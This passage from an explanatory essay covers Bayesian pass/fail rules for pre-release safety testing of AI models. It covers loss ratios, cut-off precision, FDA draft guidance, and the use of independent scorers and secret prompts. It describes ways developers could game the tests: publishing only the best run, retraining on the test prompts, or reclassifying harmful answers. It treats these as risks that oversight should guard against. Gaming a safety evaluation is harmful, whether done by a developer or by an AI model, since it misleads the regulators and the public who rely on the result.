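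The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to trust the prior. A regulator who trusts it can let the developer keep testing for as long as it likes. A regulator who doesn't should set a maximum number of requests and calculate how often a model exactly at the danger threshold would pass under the whole plan. The FDA's draft allows for both views. Companies that choose their criterion to match a false-positive rate must control that rate across all their looks at the data, and other companies must still specify a criterion for each look. The drug company EMD Serono asked the FDA to clarify what it expects from companies that don't match a false-positive rate, and suggested that they state in advance how often they will look.

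Ji reports that nobody yet clearly understands the effects of tuning a Bayesian rule to a false-positive rate, and Harrell considers the combination confusing. Harrell's talk abstract *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026) attributes the problem of multiple tests to claims that are too easy to satisfy. On that view, a regulator worried about models passing by chance could require developers to show that the harm rate is below, say, half the limit, instead of correcting the result afterwards.

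Neither side's argument covers results that the developer hides. If a developer ran ten tests of 200 requests each and published only the best one, the posterior from that test would leave out the other 1,800 requests. An outsider can calculate the correct posterior only if the developer discloses every test.

If the developer trains the model to refuse the six requests it answered and then retests it on the same 200 requests, the new result shows little about how the model would respond to others. For this reason, Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep some prompts secret.

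### Who should score the test and choose the numbers?

A developer that scores its own test can change the decision without changing the statistical method. If it reclassified three of the six harmful answers as harmless, the probability that the model exceeds the threshold would fall from 12 to 0.9 per cent, and the model would pass with a loss ratio of 100. Harmful answers are often borderline, so this could happen without dishonesty. Outside scorers who didn't know which model they were scoring or what the pass mark was would have no reason to favour a pass.

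The company also loses the most from a delay, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on the public. A company considering only its own interests might put the loss ratio at 5, which gives a cut-off of 17 per cent. It would then release the model that a public body with a ratio of 100 would hold back. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the decision involves judgements such as how to value lives and how cautious to be when evidence is poor.

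Regulators can't do all the work alone. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a strict risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that using numbers gives those estimates an "added veneer of plausibility". They suggest involving outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step will find it harder to push the total towards a particular result.

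A regulator could sensibly set the limit and the loss ratio, and an independent technical body could approve the prior and hold the secret prompts. The developer could still run most of the tests if outsiders scored a sample of the answers and could inspect the records of every run, including abandoned ones. Until a regulator takes on this role, developers can publish their own loss ratios for others to criticise.

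Outside evaluators already test some models before release. Kaur names METR and the UK AI Security Institute, and finds that such programmes do more to check whether a model's good behaviour extends to new kinds of request than whether the sample is large enough or resembles real use. Kaur also wants them to review the design of the developer's own tests. To do that well, they would need access to the model without its filters, all the counts, and permission to publish unfavourable findings. An evaluator with only the final product and a few days to test it could confirm that a danger exists but would struggle to show that it doesn't.

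### How precise should the cut-off be?

Nobody knows a loss ratio to the nearest whole number, so a cut-off of 0.99 per cent is more precise than the judgement behind it. If the responsible body believes only that the ratio is between 30 and 300, the cut-off is between 0.3 and 3.2 per cent. A developer whose model has a 12 per cent probability of exceeding the danger threshold should act whichever cut-off in that range is used, and one whose model has a 0.1 per cent probability need not. For a result within the range, such as 1 per cent, the developer should run more tests or add safeguards before release.

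The probability of exceedance calls for the same caution, because it should include the chance that the test cannot detect the danger. In the earlier example, the probability stayed above 2 per cent because of that chance, however many requests the model refused. A developer with a loss ratio of 100 would therefore have to improve the test or add safeguards that worked even if the test had missed the danger.
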